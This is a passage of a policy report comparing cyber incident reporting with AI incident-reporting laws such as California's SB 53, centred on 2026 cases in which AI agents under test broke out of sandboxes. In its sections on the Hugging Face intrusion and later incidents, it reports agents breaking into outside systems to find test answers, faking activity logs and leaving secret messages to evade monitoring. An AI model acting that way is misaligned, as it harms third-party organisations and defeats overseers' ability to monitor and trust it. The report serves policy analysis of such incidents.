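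The Board was created by executive order and had no power to demand documents. DHS sent Congress *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have written the Board into law, but Congress did not pass it. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) also recommended legislation, so that the Board could "resist the vicissitudes of political calculus".

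On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, acting homeland security secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", as quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine American telecoms companies.

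With the dismissals, the Board lost experience as well as a report. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) quotes a dismissed member who said the Board had needed a few years to settle how to investigate. A former member expected any successors to start the telecoms inquiry from scratch. In May 2025 four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the Board, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). Greene still considered the Board's future open that September.

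### The statistics bureau that Congress did not create

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to propose a national cyber strategy, recommended a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. The bureau would have studied thousands of attacks, whereas the Board studied a few closely. A 2021 Senate bill would have created such a bureau inside the Department of Homeland Security. Congress adopted many of the commission's other recommendations but not this one.

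The bill would have required data from insurers and from the firms that companies hire to respond to attacks. Breach notices cover only companies that were breached, but insurers commonly ask applicants about their defences, including applicants that hackers never attack. With those answers, a regulator could have compared how often companies with and without multi-factor authentication made a claim. It would still have had to allow for other differences, since companies that use multi-factor authentication probably take other precautions too.

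Insurers can make this comparison without a government bureau. But each sees only its own customers, asks its own questions and has a commercial reason to keep the answers private. Some have also lacked good data, like the underwriter who priced ransomware cover from her "understanding". Data collected by insurers would also leave out uninsured organisations, which may be the least protected.

A bureau would also have depended on investigators, and lawyers told Schwarcz and his co-authors that investigators often write no report. A compulsory form might have made some of them record the cause. CIRCIA gives CISA part of the bureau's job, including quarterly statistics, but the data will come only from victims' reports, which are not yet compulsory.

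### The conditions that mattered

The table compares the cases on three conditions that might help reports to reach a rule.

| Case | Common format | Knowledge of causes | Power to make a rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's controls | Partial | Broad types of breach | None, though the attorney general can sue | Non-binding advice |
| Health Security Rule | Federal reporting form | Department's own investigations | Yes | Proposal, delayed to July 2027 |
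| Pipeline directives | No dataset | Detailed, for one attack | Yes | Binding orders within weeks |
| Board's Microsoft report | No dataset | Detailed, for one attack | None | Changes at Microsoft |
| Bureau of Cyber Statistics | Planned | Planned, from insurers and investigators | None | Congress did not create it |

Authority to act seems to matter most. The TSA could issue binding orders and did so in response to a single case, while the Board knew far more about its cases but could only make recommendations. Authority was not enough for HHS, which also had its own staff, a standard form and findings from its investigations, but lost momentum when the government changed. Political attention helps explain the difference between the TSA and HHS, since petrol queues created an urgency that a rising count of medical breaches did not.

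Incident data can support specific security rules only if it shows what caused the incidents. HHS and California's attorney general both took their specific measures largely from existing guidelines because their reports gave the number of breaches but not which defences had failed. The main exception was California's rule on headings for breach letters, which addressed a problem that anyone could see by reading the letters.

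A common format mattered less to these outcomes, but the lack of one made the analysis harder. Harris's staff knew the discovery date for only 73% of the breaches, so they left the rest out of their figures on delay. HHS had consistent counts and could at least use them to estimate what its rule had to achieve.

Lasting funding for analysis matters because the work is slow. The same California office kept reading the letters, so its earlier reports could lead to a law and its later ones could check the law's effect. The Board lost all its members just after it had settled its methods.

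None of the binding security requirements in these cases came from an analysis of mandatory incident reports. The health proposal comes closest, but it is not yet a rule. Sceptics can fairly point out that officials acted fastest in response to one dramatic attack and took their remedies from existing lists. Supporters can answer that no agency in these cases had compulsory reports covering causes and defences, so the idea has not been properly tested.

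Incident reports could also have some influence without leaving a document that ties a rule to the data. For example, an attorney general can use notices to decide whom to sue, and CISA can use a confidential report to warn other companies. This makes it impossible to rule out an effect, but it is not evidence of one.

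## What must AI developers report, and how did the laws meet the incidents of 2026?

While CISA was still working on its rule for cyberattacks, three states passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious failures of their models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the only one in force that summer, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

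### What the laws require

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Every frontier developer must report incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need.

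The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires little evidence in an incident report. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It need not give the cause or the safeguards in place. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas the SEC's rule and CIRCIA both require updates.

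Reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, through a confidential portal that members of the public can also use. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 it must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies, according to the code section on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

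The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, specifies the reporting deadlines in days. The table compares SB 53 with the EU duty as the code interprets it.

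| Part | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident |
| Threshold | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception by a model that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
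| Reporting clock | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect confidential information |

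New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditors might find incidents that a developer should have reported. SB 53 has no such check, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that California would have to rely on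 the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations. In Laube and Böhme's model, companies that aren't audited stay silent, however large the fine.

### What is a critical safety incident?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, in a way that "results in death or bodily injury". The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
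- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two conditions discussed below.

The first kind is narrow. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause unless somebody was hurt. Breach notification laws, by contrast, require an organization to tell people when a thief gets their data, whether or not the thief ever uses it.

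The second kind depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. On a literal reading, such a risk "materializes" only when the harm reaches that scale. A looser reading would cover smaller harm from the same behaviour, but then it is hard to see why the legislature set such high figures.

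The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. The deception must not be part of a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and it must be evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk". The first condition spares developers from reporting deception that they deliberately test for. The second leaves a difficult judgement to the developer, much as a risk-of-harm threshold does in a breach notification law.

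### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a popular website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it revealed that it had detected and shut down an intrusion involving more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

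OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that about 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. Regulators therefore can't learn from the report whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

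On 10 August a California legislative committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

### Which words excluded it?

Mission Local quotes Snow's conclusion but not his reasons, most of which are easy to infer from the statute. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody was hurt, even though OpenAI did lose control of its models. Nobody has suggested that Hugging Face lost anything close to $1 billion, either.

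The clause on deception is harder to rule out, because agents that fake their own logs are using deceptive techniques to get around monitoring. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so it falls outside that wording, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The exclusion better fits a test in April, in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from a closed environment because a researcher had asked it to.

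So the exemption for evaluations probably doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to report the attack. That depends on whether the attack "materially increased catastrophic risk". Breaking into a company to cheat on a test is far less serious than killing 50 people, but OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A company that believed this could reasonably have reported the incident under the fourth clause. The state's reading is defensible, but the statute doesn't compel that reading.

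The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Critics of CIRCIA warned that an agency can receive too many reports, but that risk is smaller under SB 53, which applies to only a handful of developers. CISA expected tens of thousands of reports a year from more than 300,000 organisations under CIRCIA. If nine companies each reported one incident a week under SB 53, California would receive 468 a year.

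Even if the law had applied, the public might not have learned more, because OpenAI's report would have been confidential. The state's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027, may well contain no incidents. Readers could not tell from an empty summary whether developers had complied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

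### How did the other incidents come out?

Hugging Face's announcement led other companies to look through their own records. The table lists the main intrusions that became public between July and September.

| Developer | What its models entered | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the intrusion and OpenAI identified its models days later |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations, in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September |
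| Meta | Another company | Meta confirmed it in August |
| OpenAI | A dormant German wiki | Reuters reported it in early September |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a repository of software packages | Third parties reported it before OpenAI acknowledged it |
| Google | Three companies | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI | Australian government websites | Australia's prime minister announced it on 23 September |

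The details of Anthropic's incidents come from its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Meta's from CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google's from the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* covers the German and RubyGems cases.

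Developers made several of these disclosures themselves, which is better than one might expect from the record of listed companies before the SEC's rule. But they did so after the Hugging Face attack had put the whole industry under scrutiny. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It is hard to know how many they would have announced if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder.

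The German case shows how much a voluntary system depends on the developer's own definitions. OpenAI's agents took over the wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. After Reuters reported this, OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Companies have used similar reasoning to avoid sending breach notices.

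### Eighty-four days

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June while researching spending on medicines during an internal evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, which draws on BBC News, counts 84 days from the agent's first access on 18 June to OpenAI's email notifying Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. The first access fell on 19 June in Australia, so the count in local dates is 83 days.

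OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). So for about 55 of the 84 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for the other 29 it knew but had not told the agency. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

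A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period, which lasted 29 days. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have had until 27 August. But 29 days is ordinary for breach notification. It is just within Texas's limit for reporting breaches to the state attorney general, and close to the 30 days that the median Californian company took to notify victims between 2012 and 2015. To shorten the first period of 55 days, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models during tests.

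The recipient was also slow. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked it once a day and first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September, 13 days after the email.

The first notice also contained a mistake. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of September, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI also named three other public bodies whose systems its models had queried, although in at least one case the models seem to have downloaded only public material. The company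 still found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed. Change Healthcare's first figure had been wrong too. Companies that report quickly are likely to make such errors, but the errors matter less when the law requires a correction.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and wrote that it should have handled its response better. It had already published an incident disclosure policy on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia. Under the policy, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further investigation and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The policy sets no deadline for complex cases, including those that involve other organisations, so it would not have set a date for publishing either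 the Hugging Face attack or the Australian one.

OpenAI published six reports with the policy, and none mentioned Australia. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and can't show how often its models misbehave. The same limit applies to any set of reports that a company chooses for itself. To estimate a rate, a policymaker would need to know how many test runs OpenAI searched and what it counted as misbehaviour.

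### Did the older laws produce a notice?

None of these disclosures seems to have come from a breach notification law or an SEC filing, which is unsurprising given how those laws work.

Breach notification laws put the duty on the organisation that held the data. If the agents had copied the personal details of Hugging Face's customers, Hugging Face would have had to notify them, while OpenAI would have owed them nothing under these laws. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. In Australia, the government believed that the agents had taken no personal information. Solove and Hartzog criticise data security law for concentrating on the organisation that was attacked. Their criticism applies especially strongly here because the attacker was a known company.

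The SEC's rule has a similar limit. It covers incidents that threaten a listed company's own systems or information, so Meta or Google would not ordinarily have to file if one of its models entered another organization's systems. A listed victim would have to file only if the damage was material. CIRCIA would also require the victim to report, if the victim were a covered entity and CIRCIA's rule were in force.

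SB 53 was the first American law to put the reporting duty on the developer, which is the right company to bear it because only the developer can search its own test records for other victims. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions through such a search, months after they happened, in systems whose owners had noticed nothing. But even where SB 53 applies, it requires the developer to tell the state, not the victim. The closest it comes to requiring a warning to victims is a 24-hour report to an authority when lives are at risk.

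### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI became the first major AI developer to call on California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. In a letter to the governor a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked him to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if California had burdened its aerospace industry with regulations.

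OpenAI now wanted the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By serious incidents it meant conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the one on Services Australia. It might not cover the German wiki incident, since agents can take over a dormant public website without reaching anything confidential.

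The proposal improves on the current definition because it doesn't depend on death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. But it calls for monitoring without specifying whom the developer would have to tell, or how soon. It also emphasizes the stage of development, which SB 53 already handles fairly well. The act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, and its report form covers internal use. California could have required a report on the Hugging Face attack by changing only the harm threshold.

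Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener may be right, but SB 1047 required developers to report only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so officials would have faced much the same question as they did with SB 53. The audits would have made a clearer difference. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thinks California could have used the two years since the veto to start setting them up. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna would rather regulate AI at the federal level.

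### September's bills and November's lawsuit

On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bars them from auditing companies in which they have an interest. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme under which the state accredits independent organisations to assess AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that neither law requires developers to have an audit, although having one can reduce a company's legal liability. Neither law widens SB 53's definition of an incident.

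Newsom followed them on 18 September with an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also convened a group of experts to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, and raised the possibility of placing independent assessors inside AI companies. SB 53 already directs the state's technology department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025).

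A separate dispute concerns SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own safety frameworks. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI had committed to rating each new model's risk in four categories, including loss of control, and the Midas Project found no such ratings for the models released since. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. The Midas Project could make this complaint because the framework and model reports are public, but outsiders cannot check the incident reports, which are confidential.

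Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the case rests on much older and broader law than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

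The lawsuit might eventually reveal more about causes than SB 53 would have, since Bonta wants to prove that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, and the company would have to answer. Bonta's office said that it could not establish the full extent of the attacks because OpenAI had not yet answered detailed questions, and that the known ones "may just be the tip of the iceberg". Litigation also gives the company's lawyers a reason to be careful about what they write down, as Schwarcz and his co-authors found after data breaches.

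### Washington and Canberra

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on frontier developers and require federal assessments of their models, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors*. That same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements, including incident reporting and independent audits. The blog argues that the companies responsible for the incidents are largely writing the response to them, and that large developers can afford compliance departments while smaller rivals can't. It also points out that audits and reports don't fix a badly isolated test environment, though an auditor who examined the environment beforehand could presumably have noticed the problem.

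President Trump, by contrast, announced on 29 September that leading technology executives had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The next day, Newsom criticised the lack of federal rules and left open the possibility of recalling the legislature for a special session on AI.

A federal reporting law could displace California's. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent, even if they don't provide for any report to California. This would spare developers the overlapping reports that companies complain about in cybersecurity, but California might then have to ask the federal government about incidents at companies based in the state.

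Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A government taskforce is reviewing how officials handle incidents caused by AI, and its findings will feed into the bill. The review includes the inbox that Services Australia checked once a day.

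## Which lessons from cyber reporting carry over to AI?

On 18 November 2026, Newsom's four-member expert panel recommended that California widen the range of AI incidents that developers must report and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants the state to set safety standards, require independent testing and be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

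A year earlier, California had chosen disclosure over binding rules, partly because it expected reports to show which rules it needed. The incidents that prompted the panel became public without any report under SB 53. This reopens the debate over whether to gather evidence or regulate first, and experience with cyber incident reporting is relevant to it.

### Why gather evidence first?

SB 53 grew out of a working group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), starts from how little outsiders know. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 leading developers on what they publish. They averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing what happens after a model's release. Without this information, officials have to choose between acting too early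 and acting too late, which the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* calls the evidence dilemma.

A reporting duty seems attractive because it puts little burden on developers and is easy to adjust. A developer has to report only when something has gone wrong. The agency learns which harms occur without having to list them all in advance, and can then check whether an existing regulator has the power to deal with them, so new law is needed only where none does. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) draws the same conclusion from social media, where platforms did not have to report harms systematically, so policymakers knew little about them until there was a crisis over mental health.

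Incident reporting also appeals to people who want little regulation. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Supporters and opponents of strict rules can each expect the reports to support their position, which probably helped SB 53 pass where SB 1047 had failed.

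The agreement among these documents is less impressive than it looks, because a small group wrote most of them. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and the Carnegie study. He also co-wrote *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, which called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures" (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025). The Stanford brief's three authors had all worked on the California report.

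Bommasani and colleagues cite California's breach notification law as a precedent because the legislature has widened it several times as evidence of new threats appeared. This shows that a reporting law can adapt, but not that the notices supplied the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also expect the benefits of CISA's incident reporting to "far exceed" its costs, although CISA's proposal estimated a dollar value only for the costs.

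### What do the critics object to?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against treating thin evidence as a reason to wait. It criticizes a 2024 statement by 17 researchers, published on Stanford RegLab's website, arguing that governments should adopt "highly committal" AI policy only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard.

Their first complaint is that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published the decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. Openly hostile statements that a model makes about a group of people are easy to count, but its subtler biases are harder to detect and so get less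 attention.

A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each mission had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of all nine succeeding would still have been 39% (0.9⁹), so engineers could learn very little from the record about a risk of that size.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries facing regulation, such as tobacco and fossil fuels, have often asked for more research in order to delay it. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) makes the same criticism of Newsom's working group, which reported more than halfway through the legislative year and did not address who should pay for harm. The criticism is only partly fair, because the group's report came out in June 2025 and SB 53 became law that autumn, so any delay was short. But the law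 did not address liability either.

Yet Casper and colleagues also include incident reporting among 15 measures they would adopt immediately, along with a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work and what they must document, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. They argue that weak evidence is a reason to introduce a reporting duty sooner, because reporting produces evidence, even if it may be a reason to postpone a ban.

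The two camps therefore disagree mainly about what governments should do while the reports come in. The history of cyber reporting supports the critics on this point. More than twenty years after the first breach notification law, no binding security requirement in the cases examined earlier has come from an analysis of mandatory reports, so a legislature that waited for such an analysis before making any rules would still have none.

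In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure seldom works because it relies on people to read notices, understand them and act on them, and most people do not. Lawmakers keep requiring it because it costs the government little and offends few voters. Breach letters fit their argument well, since many recipients ignore them. An incident report goes to officials whose job includes reading it, so the objection is much weaker there, as long as those officials exist and know what to look for.

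A related worry is "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of reform. Bommasani and colleagues answer that this is less likely if the public can see the information and the government has a concrete plan for analysing it and basing decisions on it. SB 53 meets neither condition for incident reports. It keeps them confidential, and it requires the state to review them and publish a yearly summary, but not to base any decisions on them.

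### How do AI incidents differ from breaches?

The value of cyber's lessons for AI depends on how alike the incidents are. The table compares them on six features.

| Feature | Cyber incidents | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | More than 300,000 organisations under CISA's proposal | A handful of developers |
| Victims | Usually a list of customers or patients | Sometimes an organisation, sometimes nobody yet |
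| Cause | Often an outside attacker | Often the developer's own model |
| Detection | Difficult, because intruders hide | Possible from the developer's own records, if it looks |
| Near misses | Mostly outside the rules | Perhaps the most useful events to study |
| Repetition | One weakness can affect thousands of organisations | Several developers can make the same mistake, but models change quickly |

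A data breach usually has victims who might eventually notice it, such as customers whose cards stop working. Some AI incidents do too; for example, Hugging Face discovered its intruder before OpenAI named its models as the cause. But when a model deceives its developer during a test, nobody outside the company has any reason to complain, so the incident may never become public unless the developer discloses it.

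A company that hackers have attacked can present itself as the victim of a crime, and two SEC commissioners wanted their agency to treat SolarWinds customers that way. A developer whose own model broke into someone else's network can't do this, so it has more to fear from lawsuits and prosecutors and more reason to keep quiet. The theft of a model's weights is the exception because it closely resembles an ordinary breach, with an outside thief and a company that has lost something valuable.

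Developers are better able to find out what happened because they can search their own records of what an agent did, as OpenAI did in the Australian case. But the records help only if the developer reads them soon and protects them from the model.

CISA's proposal leaves out attacks that fail. For AI, the failures may matter as much as the successes, because a model that tries to leave a closed test environment and can't has shown the same tendency as one that gets out. The only difference may be how well the environment was built. Other industries collect such near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm.

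Thousands of organisations can run the same program and share its flaws, so a quick warning from one lets the others fix them. Quick warnings could also help AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues note that a trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on models from other companies. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real systems during tests. If the first developer to notice had warned the others, they could have checked their test environments months earlier. But developers replace their models quickly, so a finding about how one model behaves goes out of date sooner than a finding about how developers isolate their tests.

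### What can twenty incidents show?

The small number of AI developers limits what anyone can learn by counting incidents. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. The Identity Theft Resource Center records a little over 3,000 American breaches a year, so the count would typically vary by about 55, or 2%. If a new law cut breaches by 10%, from 3,000 to 2,700, the fall of 300 would stand out clearly, because chance alone typically makes two such years differ by about 75 (√(3,000 + 2,700)). A researcher would still have to show that the law caused the fall.

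If developers report 20 AI incidents a year, chance would typically move the count by about 4.5 (the square root of 20), or 22%. A law that prevented 10% of incidents would lower the count to 18, but two such years typically differ by about 6 through chance alone. The count would have to fall to 9 before chance became an unlikely explanation. For a 10% drop to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, a researcher would need roughly 37 years of reports from before the law and 37 from after it.

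Twenty incidents is a reasonable guess at the scale. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) quotes a statement on the panel's proposals that refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Under SB 53's present definition, the number of reportable incidents could be zero, but a year with none could also be due to chance. If reportable incidents happened three times a year on average, about one year in twenty would have none (e⁻³ ≈ 5%).

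Real counts will probably vary more than this because AI incidents are not independent. One badly isolated test environment can cause several incidents, and a company that searches its old records may find a dozen in a week.

Officials will therefore have to study AI incidents one at a time, as air crash investigators do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list what an investigator would need to know about the Hugging Face attack: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, whether there had been earlier warning signs, and how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the breach. SB 53 requires almost none of this information, which would show whether the attack came from a careless set-up that any developer could fix or from a tendency in the models that will get worse.

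Counting near misses could make incident counts useful again. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. At 300 to 1, 20 harmful AI incidents would come with 6,000 near misses, and random variation would change that count by only about 1%. But nobody knows the ratio for AI. The count would also depend on how closely each developer monitored its models, so a company that doubled its monitoring would seem to have become more dangerous.

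Developers can partly correct for this by reporting how many runs they searched. Suppose one developer finds 40 escape attempts in 2 million test runs, and another finds 10 in 200,000. The second found a quarter as many attempts, but its rate is 50 per million runs, compared with 20 for the first. Regulators would have to check that the two companies ran similar tests and monitored them equally well. Even so, breach registers have never included a figure comparable to the number of runs searched.

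### Lessons that carry over

Reports of AI incidents should go to a government body because the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident. This is a better argument than the one from cyber, which rests partly on Kesari's results. Wei and Heim take those results as a sign that notifying a regulator may have deterred companies from unsafe practices, but Vaaler and Greenwood's findings make that reading doubtful.

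Which agency receives incident reports affects what companies disclose. Wei and Heim observe that agencies with the power to punish can hold companies responsible, while agencies without it tend to get franker reports, and that few systems manage both. In July 2025, the draft of California's SB 53 sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general still enforces it, so companies have little reason to be franker.

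Arnold and Llerena doubt that a state agency is enough. States often lack the expertise to assess a threat to national security, and some state laws restrict what officials can pass on about a developer's internal use of its models. They want states to share reports with federal officials, and the federal government to share some of them with allies, under rules that protect company secrets.

Legislators should also set the reporting threshold carefully, though the main risk in AI is making it too narrow, whereas in cyber it is making it too broad. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields had buried useful reports among trivial ones. Companies have given CISA the same warning, but it applies much less when only a handful of developers report.

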